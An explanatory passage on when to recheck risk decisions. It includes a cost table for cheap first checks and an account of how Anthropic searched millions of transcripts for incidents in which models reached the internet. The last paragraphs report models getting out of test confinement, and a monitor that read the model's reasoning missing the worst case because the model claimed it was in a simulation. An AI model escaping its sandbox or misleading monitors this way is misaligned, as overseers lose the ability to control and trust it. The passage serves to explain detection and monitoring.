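A small chance of ruin can also have the same expected loss as a modest regular expense, even though a company can't recover from ruin. And the company that pays *C* often doesn't bear most of *L*. Boeing would have had to pay for another review of MCAS, but passengers and crews died for the lack of one. A company that counts only its own losses will reopen too few decisions. For dangers like these, it makes more sense to fix the required reviews in advance and do them regardless of the latest estimate of *p*. The rule can still help decide how thorough each review should be.

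### What a cheap first check adds

A team can do a quick check of a decision first and save the full review for records that look doubtful, though much of the argument about cost assumes that it must either review the decision fully or leave it alone. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case point out that they could have done something like a quick check if they had been working closely with the company, rejecting the case on grounds they found very early and asking for the missing information before spending more time on it.

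Suppose a company has 1,000 records of accepted risks, and 50 have lapsed. Each lapse will cost $2,000 if nobody notices it. A full review of one record costs $200 and finds a lapse, if there is one, 80 per cent of the time. A quick check costs $5 per record and flags 90 per cent of the lapsed records, but also 10 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Full review of every record | Quick check first |
|---|---|---|
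| Cost of quick checks | None | $5,000 |
| Full reviews needed | 1,000 | 140 |
| Cost of full reviews | $200,000 | $28,000 |
| Lapsed records found | 40 | 36 |
| Loss avoided | $80,000 | $72,000 |
| Net result | $120,000 lost | $39,000 gained |

Reviewing everything would waste money here, but if the company does a quick check first, it finds nearly as many problems and gains more than it spends.

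Anthropic used the same approach on a much larger scale when it looked for further break-ins. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Its model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that matched, about 2 per cent, more closely. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

A quick check can give false reassurance if it covers the wrong material. Anthropic's first scan, in July, covered only about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. It missed a set that included the January incident. Anthropic came across that set only while gathering material for METR, the outside organisation investigating the incidents.

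A team can find out how much its check misses by trying it on cases with known answers. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on transcripts of its three main incidents, the monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. A quick check that covers the decision record but not the product has the same weakness.
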